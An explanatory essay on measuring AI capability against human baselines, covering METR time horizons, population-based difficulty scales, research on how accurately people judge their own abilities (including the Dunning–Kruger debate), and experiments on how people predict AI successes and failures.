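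Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's sample of people is very small and biased. METR estimates that 80% of individual times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Some tasks had no successful human time, so a researcher estimated their length, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four. These errors particularly affect the longest tasks, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out no reduction or a 60% reduction.

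Task lengths also depend on counting only successful attempts. If one person finishes a task in 4 hours and nine others give up after 20 hours, it counts as a 4-hour task, even though it has no length for the other nine. If METR timed a random sample of adults instead of programmers, most of its tasks would have no length, because few adults could finish them in any amount of time.

A task that takes people longer is not always harder for a machine. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes falls in the middle of this range, but a customer would learn little from it about whether GPT-5 could do a particular two-hour task.

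Occasional failures on very easy tasks can raise a model's horizon. METR took Claude Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. Although this only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The original failures had made the fitted curve slope gently, which kept it high for long tasks. Without them, a steeper curve fitted better and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

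Even with these faults, the time horizon is a clear improvement on school grades. It has a true zero and a unit that people understand, and a 12-hour task takes twice as long as a six-hour one. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons were very different. These trends are good evidence that models are improving quickly on well-defined work, but a model whose horizon has doubled is not twice as capable in any other sense.

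### Faults in published human baselines

METR describes its testers in unusual detail. In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed the human baselines used in AI evaluations and found common faults, including testing too few people or whoever was easiest to recruit, giving people and models different questions, and failing to report uncertainty.

Whether a model scores above or below humans can depend on how many people were tested, which questions they answered, and who they were. Suppose 20 people average 70% on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The true average of the group they represent could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 77%, so a model that scores 74% might be above or below it. If the people answered only 50 of the 500 questions the model answered, those 50 might also have been easier than the rest. The choice of people matters just as much. On GPQA, a test of hard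 science questions, Aschenbrenner used an expert baseline of about 80%. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives about 70% for experts on a subset called GPQA Diamond. A model that scores 75% would be above the expert baseline only if the 70% figure is used.

### Levels based on the world's population

Romero and colleagues want to replace such samples with one reference group, everyone alive. They start from the ADeLe scales, which Lexin Zhou and colleagues published in 2025. ADeLe rates every test question on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension, modelling other minds and knowledge of the natural sciences. A language model assigns each rating, from 0 to 5 or more, by following a written guide. A question about tax might rate 3 for applied knowledge, 2 for quantitative reasoning and 0 for spatial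 reasoning. One of the 18 demands, volume, is based on the logarithm of the time a competent person needs, which is METR's unit.

These ratings are criterion-referenced, because they describe what the question requires. But a 3 for reasoning and a 3 for knowledge need not be equally demanding. Romero and colleagues put them on a common scale with the formula

*L* = −log_B(*p*),

where *L* is the level, *p* is the share of the world's population expected to answer correctly, and *B* is a base that can differ between dimensions. Each additional level divides the share of successful people by *B*. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that one person in a thousand can answer is at level 3.

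Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so language models estimate *p*. One example comes from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Pupils are given the formula *n*/*P* = 140, where *n* is the number of steps per minute and *P* is the length of a pace in metres. They have to calculate the walking speed of a man whose pace is 0.80 metres, which is about 5.4 kilometres an hour. 19% of the pupils solved it. The language model is given the question, that percentage and a description of the pupils, and estimates how many people worldwide would succeed, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, illness and mental decline.

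Suppose it answers 10%. With a base of 10, the question is at level 1. Romero and colleagues found, however, that one base doesn't suit every dimension. They compared the ADeLe ratings with the estimated success rates and fitted a separate base for each group of dimensions:

| Demand | Base *B* | Fall in the share who succeed over three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 31.95 | About 33,000 times |
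| Attention | 17.19 | About 5,100 times |
| Metacognition | 6.70 | About 300 times |
| Knowledge | 5.08 | About 130 times |
| Forming concepts | 3.17 | About 32 times |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.74 | About 5 times |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.60 | About 4 times |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.26 | 2 times |

The same 10% puts the footprint question at level 4.2 with the base for quantitative reasoning, but at 1.4 with the base for knowledge. Three levels of volume thus separate people far more than three levels of comprehension do, a difference the original ratings did not show. Romero and colleagues suggest revising the guides to make the steps more equal.

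The estimates of the bases are rough. For modelling other minds, the estimated success rate rose with the level instead of falling, probably because there were too few questions. The formula implies that everyone succeeds at level 0, but the line fitted for spatial reasoning implies that only a few people in a hundred would. The dataset left out questions with pictures, which may have removed most of the easy spatial ones.

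### How accurate the estimates are

Romero and colleagues tested the language models by giving them the results of one group, such as younger people or the pupils of one country, and asking them to estimate the results of the full sample, which were already known. On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, five models were wrong by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. Using the group's own result without adjustment was less accurate, with an average error of 6.8 points.

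They helped much less on TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, where the unadjusted results were apparently about as accurate, and perhaps more so. Their average errors were 12 to 16 points, compared with 12.9 for the unadjusted results. Their estimates correlated with the true results at 0.53 to 0.71, compared with an average of 0.83 for the unadjusted results.

The errors followed a geographical pattern. Estimates and results correlated at 0.59 for a cluster of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but at only 0.02 for a cluster that included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to cultural distance and say it shows that the method's errors are not random. But most people live outside the English-speaking countries, so the method seems weakest for much of the population it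 is meant to represent.

Estimates for the whole world can't be checked against a known answer, and the models disagreed widely on them. On TIMSS questions, DeepSeek's estimates for humanity differed from the pupils' results by 9 points on average, while the other four models' estimates differed by 43 to 45. The choice of language model can therefore move a question a long way along the scale. With a base of 10, a question that half of humanity can answer is at level 0.3, and one that 10% can answer is at level 1.

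Romero and colleagues report that, once the scales are comparable, current AI models have higher levels on knowledge than on other dimensions. This fits the jagged profiles that other tests have found, and it is more informative than a single comparison with "the average person". But the higher knowledge levels are also partly a result of using the whole world as the norm. People know a lot about their own surroundings and little about everyone else's, while a language model has read about nearly all of them. About one person in 20,000 speaks Icelandic, so a question in Icelandic that any six-year-old in Reykjavik could answer would be at level 4.3 with a base of 10. This is because the formula measures how rare success is, and success can be rare for reasons other than difficulty.

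Romero and colleagues acknowledge that a reference group of the world's population includes babies and people with dementia, which may make "human level" easier for AI to reach. They argue that the reference group only sets the units, and that one can then place doctors, teenagers or a language model on the scale and compare them directly.

### When almost nobody succeeds

The scale becomes harder to use as *p* approaches zero. With a base of 10, only one person in 100,000 can answer a question at level 5. The original ICAR sample, of almost 97,000 people, would contain about one such person. On a multiple-choice test, guessing hides such people completely. If nobody knows the answer to a question with four options, about a quarter of people will still get it right, so the question's measured level can't exceed 0.6. The top levels are therefore extrapolations, like an IQ of 200.

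If exactly one living person could answer a question, *p* would be about one in 8 billion and the level about 9.9. If nobody could, *p* would be zero and the formula would give no finite level. The scale therefore can't distinguish between easier and harder problems that nobody can solve, or between a machine that solves one of them and a machine that solves a hundred.

Romero and colleagues defend their choice of unit by comparing it to the average human foot, which people could use as a unit of length to measure other objects. This works for objects longer than any foot because one can lay a ruler end to end. James Watt's horsepower, another of their examples, also extends far beyond the strongest horse because an engineer can measure how much weight an engine lifts and how fast. The levels have no such operation for extending the scale, because −log_B(*p*) is defined only by the people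 who succeed.

A scale based on hours of human work extends somewhat further. A panel of experts can estimate that a program would take one engineer 20 years to write, even if nobody has ever spent 20 years on it. But they can do this only for work they already know how to do. For a problem whose solution nobody could describe in advance, the estimate would be a guess about how long people would take, and it would change as soon as someone found a shorter method.

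## How well people judge their own abilities and other minds by them

An engineer estimating how long a colleague would need for a job often starts from how long she would need herself. People do much the same when they call a dog clever or say that a chatbot is as smart as a student, usually without any test. Such judgements depend on how well people know their own abilities and understand their own thinking.

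### Self-estimates and test scores

*How Smart Do You Think You Are?* (Freund and Kasten, 2011) combined 154 results from 41 studies in which people estimated their own intelligence and also took a test. The overall correlation between estimates and test scores was 0.33. By comparison, people's scores on two sittings of the WAIS-5, an intelligence test, correlate at 0.93.

Suppose that self-estimates, like IQ scores, have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. With a correlation of 0.33, people who put themselves at 130 would have an average IQ of 100 + 0.33 × 30, or about 110, and a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − 0.33²), or about 14.2. About 95% of them would score between 82 and 138, and about a quarter would score below 100. Without a self-estimate, the 95% range is 71 to 129, so knowing the self-estimate moves the range up but hardly narrows it. If we picked two people at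 random, the one with the higher self-estimate would have the higher IQ about 61% of the time.

Freund and Kasten found that people judged their own abilities more accurately when asked to compare themselves with a clearly defined group, and when asked about ability with numbers rather than intelligence in general. People should therefore answer "How good are you at arithmetic compared with your classmates?" more accurately than "How intelligent are you?"

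Self-estimates of other abilities are about as accurate. Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, averaged the results of 22 earlier meta-analyses, which are studies that pool other studies, and got a mean correlation of 0.29. The results varied by ability:

| Ability | Correlation between self-estimate and performance |
|---|---|
| Competence in a language | 0.63 |
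| Academic ability | 0.33 |
| Intelligence | 0.33 |
| Sport | 0.31 |
| Skills at work | 0.26 |
| Medical skills | 0.22 |
| Memory | 0.15 |
| Nonverbal skills, such as reading faces | 0.09 |

Zell and Krizan attribute the extremes to feedback. Someone who speaks a foreign language badly soon finds out, but people who think they can spot a liar seldom learn whether they were right. The figure for languages comes from a single meta-analysis, though, so it may be too high. People judged themselves more accurately on simple tasks than on complex ones (0.32 against 0.20). Those who rated themselves after doing the task were hardly more accurate than those who rated themselves before it (0.29 against 0.27).

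Errors in the tests explain part of the weak relationship. Correcting for them in ten of the meta-analyses raised the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.35, which is still low. A correlation doesn't depend on averages, so it can't show whether people rate themselves too high or too low.

### The Dunning–Kruger dispute

The best-known claim about the direction of these errors comes from a 1999 study in which the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students on humour, logical reasoning and English grammar, and asked them how well they had done compared with others. PsyPost's *Everything you thought you knew about the Dunning-Kruger effect might be wrong* (2023) reports that the lowest-scoring quarter thought they had done better than 62% of the test-takers, and the highest-scoring quarter guessed 68%. On average, a bottom quarter does better than 12.5% and a top quarter better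 than 87.5%, so the weakest students overestimated their rank by 49.5 percentage points and the strongest underestimated theirs by 19.5.

Kruger and Dunning explained this as a double burden, in which the same lack of knowledge causes mistakes and keeps people from noticing them. For example, a student who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it without noticing.

However, nearly the same numbers would appear if no student, strong or weak, had any insight into their own ability. If everyone guessed that they were at the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter would overestimate their rank by 52.5 points on average, and the top quarter would underestimate theirs by 22.5. The pattern appears whenever most people think they are somewhat above average and their guesses have little to do with their scores. Luck adds to the effect. The bottom quarter on any test includes some students who had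 a bad day, and an accurate estimate of their usual ability looks inflated next to that day's score. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) fits the data almost perfectly with a model that includes only random error and the upper and lower limits on scores, with no psychology.

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, looked for two patterns that regression alone would not produce. If less able people have less insight, their self-estimates should be more scattered around the trend, and the trend should be curved. In their sample of 929 people, the distance of self-estimates from the trend was almost uncorrelated with IQ (−0.05), and the trend was a straight line.

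In *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, Hiller (2023) objects to how the two researchers converted people's answers into IQ points. Participants had marked one of 25 boxes to show how their intelligence compared with other people's, and the researchers turned the boxes into IQs from 40 to 160 in steps of five. Box 20 became an IQ of 135, which is higher than 99% of people have. Hiller thinks that someone who marks box 20 more likely means "smarter than about 80% of people", an IQ of about 112. Box 10 became 85, when the person probably meant about 96. The conversion would then hide overestimates by people with low scores and exaggerate those by people with high scores, which could cancel out a real Dunning–Kruger effect. By Stevens's classification of scales, this is a mistake, because the boxes give only an order and the researchers treated them as equal steps. Hiller admits that he hasn't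 tested what the participants had in mind.

In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths repeated two of the original tests with about 4,000 people each. They first showed that a perfectly reasonable person could produce the basic pattern. Suppose two students both expect to get 6 out of 10 answers right, and each guesses a score halfway between that expectation and how the test seemed to go. The one who got 2 right will guess 4, and the one who got 10 right will guess 8. They then added to the model a rate at which people misjudge whether their answers are correct. In one version this rate was the same for everyone, and in another it was higher for people with low scores. In one simulated example, someone who gets every answer wrong misjudges 40% of their answers, and someone with a perfect score misjudges 10%. The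 version with different rates fitted people's estimates better for both grammar and logic, which supports Kruger and Dunning.

Later studies disagree about the double burden. *Skill and self-knowledge* used puzzles with grids of shapes, like those in IQ tests, and is presented in its subtitle as an "empirical refutation" of the idea. Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, found support for it. They gave 383 students an English test, and low scorers were highly confident in their wrong answers as well as their right ones. Dawson and de Meza (2026), in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, propose that overconfidence evolved as a signal of ability. According to the University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head*, they reanalysed data from thousands of people, allowing for chance in both the scores and the predictions,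 and found that the most able people were the most overconfident.

The double burden may exist for skills like grammar, where spotting a mistake takes the same knowledge as avoiding it, but not necessarily for every skill. The popular version, that stupid people don't know they are stupid, goes well beyond the evidence. *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people who know little about politics generally admit it. The strong students in the 1999 study were poor judges too, which matters more for comparisons between minds. From the bottom quarter to the top, the students' real rank rose by 75 points, but their guesses rose by only 6.

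### Judging oneself while using AI

People find it harder to judge their own performance when a machine does part of the work. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2025), Daniela Fernandes and colleagues asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test using ChatGPT. The participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population working without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. The usual Dunning–Kruger pattern disappeared, since strong and weak participants overestimated themselves alike. A second study with 452 people gave similar results.

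One explanation is that people normally use the feeling of difficulty as a warning. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research in which instant, fluent answers remove this warning, so users accept them without checking. The review was limited to harmful effects. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports a newer experiment in which 704 people predicted their scores on a final test worth up to six points. On average, they underestimated their scores by 0.93 points in the group without AI and by 0.53 to 0.68 points in the four groups with it, and these differences between groups could be due to chance. So AI does not always make people overconfident. Judging a result produced together with a chatbot may be harder than predicting one's own test score.

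The same experiment shows that people judge their individual answers better than the correlations near 0.3 might suggest. In the group without AI, a person was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. People can often tell that they are unsure of an answer even if they have little idea how they compare with others.

### What people can observe of their own thinking

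People can know that an answer is probably right without knowing how they arrived at it. In their 1977 paper *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one experiment, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No one gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it might have had an effect when the researchers asked directly.

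Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own choices much as an onlooker would, by thinking of a plausible reason. Someone who chooses a pair of stockings cites the knit or the sheerness because those are normal reasons to like stockings. The experiment is less decisive than it looks, because the shoppers may have worked from left to right and kept switching to the latest pair when it seemed at least as good as the one before. Position would then have affected their choice only indirectly, and they would not have been entirely wrong to deny choosing a pair for its place in the row. Even so, the reasons they gave could not have been the real ones, since the stockings did not differ.

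People also overrate how well they understand familiar things. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked students to rate their understanding of devices such as zips, flush toilets, cylinder locks and helicopters. The students then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of these worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, because trying to explain the devices had exposed gaps they had not known about. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. Ratings fell little or not at all for the plots of films or procedures such as baking biscuits, so writing an explanation does not by itself make people more modest.

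People can use a zip every day without knowing how its teeth lock together, even though they can inspect it. They recognise faces just as routinely, but nobody can observe the steps involved. When people say that a machine does not "really" recognise faces the way they do, they are comparing it with their own theory of how they recognise faces, which may be no better than their account of how a zip works. Relying on such a theory is one way to end up with the exaggerated picture of human thinking that Buckner calls anthropofabulation.

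### Moravec's observation

The roboticist Hans Moravec described what this ignorance means for machines in *Mind Children* (1988). Computers could already match adults at checkers and on some intelligence-test items, but giving them a one-year-old's perception and movement was difficult or impossible. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) begins with the psychologist Steven Pinker's summary that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard".

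The feeling of effort reflects how much slow, conscious thought a task demands, and such thought is a small part of what the brain does. To pick up a cup, a robot has to work out which of perhaps a million brightness values from its camera belong to the cup and which to its shadow or the table. It must then estimate the cup's shape and distance, choose a grip, and keep correcting its arm as it moves. People do all this while talking about something else. Multiplying 47 by 86 takes only a few steps, but most people find it tiring because they have to carry out each step consciously and remember the results.

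Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve seeing and moving, so animals are extremely good at both. Abstract reasoning is so recent that people are still bad at it, which makes them easier for a machine to match. But language is also recent, and computers played good chess decades before they could hold a conversation. The supply of examples may matter more than evolutionary age. Engineers could train language models on an enormous amount of written text, but no similar record exists of what hands and muscles do.

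Another criticism is that the pattern comes partly from which examples people remember. Adding two single-digit numbers is easy for people and computers, and predicting next year's share prices is hard for both, but only mismatches attract attention as paradoxes. A fair test would take a large set of tasks, chosen in advance, and compare how hard they are for people and for machines. Dreyfuss and Raux did this within one subject, using 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions from the school test TIMSS. They measured human difficulty by the share of adults who got a question wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% of the questions correctly, compared with 67% for people. Human difficulty explained only 0.2% of the variation in whether ChatGPT succeeded, so the questions that were harder for people were not noticeably harder or easier for ChatGPT.

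We also can't use the observation to predict how long a task will stay hard. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) listed self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as technologies that had proved much harder than many expected, and she blamed a poor understanding of intelligence itself. Conversation became feasible for machines soon afterwards. Her diagnosis could still be right, because the people who thought in the 1960s that conversation would be simple were wrong by half a century.

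These misjudgments don't invalidate an objective test. A woman who thinks her IQ is 130 gets the same marks for the same answers as one who thinks hers is 90, and an examiner can mark an answer without knowing how the test-taker reached it. But people's intuitions affect which tests exist. Researchers spent decades on chess partly because it seems to require exceptional intelligence, while IQ tests don't include crossing a crowded room. Test designers may also misjudge what other people can do, so a measured human baseline, even one with the usual faults, is better than their own guess. Intuition has its largest effect after the test, when people use the result to judge abilities the test didn't measure.

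### Predicting an AI's successes from human difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux used their mathematics questions to study how people make such predictions. They asked 222 people to predict how a randomly chosen person would do on a question, and 911 others to predict how ChatGPT would do, and paid them for accuracy. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a question, the predicted chance of success fell by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants still gave human difficulty about half as much weight for ChatGPT as for a person, although it was almost useless for predicting ChatGPT's results.

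The participants then saw whether the test-taker had solved a different question, and could revise their prediction. They lost more confidence after a failure on an easy question than on a hard one, and gained more after a success on a hard question. This is sensible when the test-taker is a person. Suppose strong pupils solve an easy question 95% of the time and a hard one 60% of the time, while weak pupils solve them 80% and 15% of the time. A failure on the easy question is then four times as likely to come from a weak pupil as from a strong one (20% against 5%), but a failure on the hard question is only about twice as likely (85% against 40%). A success on the hard question is four times as likely to come from a strong pupil, but a success on the easy question is only about 1.2 times as likely.

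This reasoning requires one scale of ability for the test-takers and one scale of difficulty for the questions. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that people put AI on the same scales, using a difficulty of

λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for AI),

where λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly they project. If a question has a difficulty of 80 for people and 20 for the machine, someone with a λ of 0.5 will treat it as a 50. That person will be too impressed when the machine solves it. In short, people use a human-relative scale even when nobody has given them one.

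Experience only partly corrects the mistake. In a second experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose whether to give a question to a person or to an AI, and saw the result each time. People solved the 30 "blue" questions 78% of the time and the 30 "green" ones 23% of the time, while the AI solved 66% of each colour. Participants then chose again for ten questions of each colour. Giving the blue ones to people and the green ones to the AI would produce 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI.

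Half of the participants had worked with an AI that had a name, appeared to type its answers and was described in sentences such as "it solved the question". The others had worked with a neutral "black box". In the first group, 34% gave the AI all the work and 55% chose the best division of work, compared with 15% and 73% in the second. So making a machine seem human can lead people to expect a human pattern of abilities. Still, most people in both groups chose the best division, and those who gave the AI all the work lost little more than one correct answer in 20.

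### Strange mistakes

The next experiment concerned Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData. Dreyfuss and Raux collected pairs of real conversations in which Dewey had failed to answer the same question. Parents had rated the two answers equally useless, but one misunderstanding was more natural than the other. To illustrate, Dreyfuss and Raux imagine a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy. A reply about where to install the seat is useless but understandable, while one about brands of baby food is bizarre.

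People who saw the bizarre failures lost more trust in Dewey. Afterwards, 39% of them chose to receive a link to the chatbot instead of parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the natural failures. Only 1.3% (about six people) later used it, compared with 3.3% (about 15). Dreyfuss and Raux consider this loss of trust a mistake because Dewey's answers are mostly very useful. But the participants had seen only failures, and a bizarre reply is a reasonable warning sign in an unfamiliar system. The study shows clearly that people react to how human an error looks, but it is weaker evidence that they would be wrong to do so with a machine they don't know.

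*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) describes earlier studies in which people also used their own eyesight to infer what a machine vision system could see. They underestimated the system's reliability when it missed something that looked obvious to them.

A study of students in Shenzhen adds very little to this evidence. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (Cun, Ren and colleagues, 2025), students rated the logic of two short texts, one by a chatbot and one by a student. The human text got higher average marks, and Cun and colleagues conclude that beliefs about AI's reasoning had distorted the ratings. But they used only one pair of texts, and the chatbot's text contained invented evidence, so a lower mark may have been fair. In their follow-up survey, the students who preferred the human text had a slightly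 higher opinion of AI's logic (3.76 on average) than those who preferred the chatbot's (3.46), which is the opposite of what we would expect from biased readers.

### Generalising from one answer to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied a much wider range of questions, from 79 tasks that included law, literature and logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and then estimated again. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 of these judgements. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. For example, they saw no connection between a question about a television comedy and one about arithmetic. When they did see a connection, a wrong answer was more likely than a right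 one to change their estimate.

These inferences can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model is more capable, but a user might correctly use the first only for arithmetic and then trust the second with all of mathematics. If the user had 100 questions of each type, the first model would get 100 questions and answer them all correctly, while the second would get 300 and answer 200 correctly. The second gives twice as many correct answers but also 100 wrong ones, so which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

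Vafa and colleagues built the harm of misplaced trust into a score. If people give a model a probability *b* of answering a question correctly, the model earns *b* when it is right and α × (1 − *b*) when it is wrong. The number α sets how much wrong answers matter. With α = 1, which suits a user who relies on the model whenever success seems more likely than failure, GPT-4 had the best score of eight models, 0.569. With α = 99, which suits a user who relies on the model only when 99% sure it will be right, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379. They conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

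However, the effect at high stakes is small. With α = 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people gave it a little over a 60% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong. The best score at that level, 0.392 for a small model called Alpaca, also implies a little over 60%. The beliefs in this comparison came from a program trained to imitate the participants, and each prediction relied on a single earlier answer. The firmer result is that people trusted every model far too much after seeing one answer.

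*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people overestimated AI agents relative to themselves and expected an agent's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Epoch AI found that models' scores are correlated across benchmarks, but that finding only compares models with one another. It doesn't justify expecting a model that beats most people at mathematics to beat them at reading a clock.
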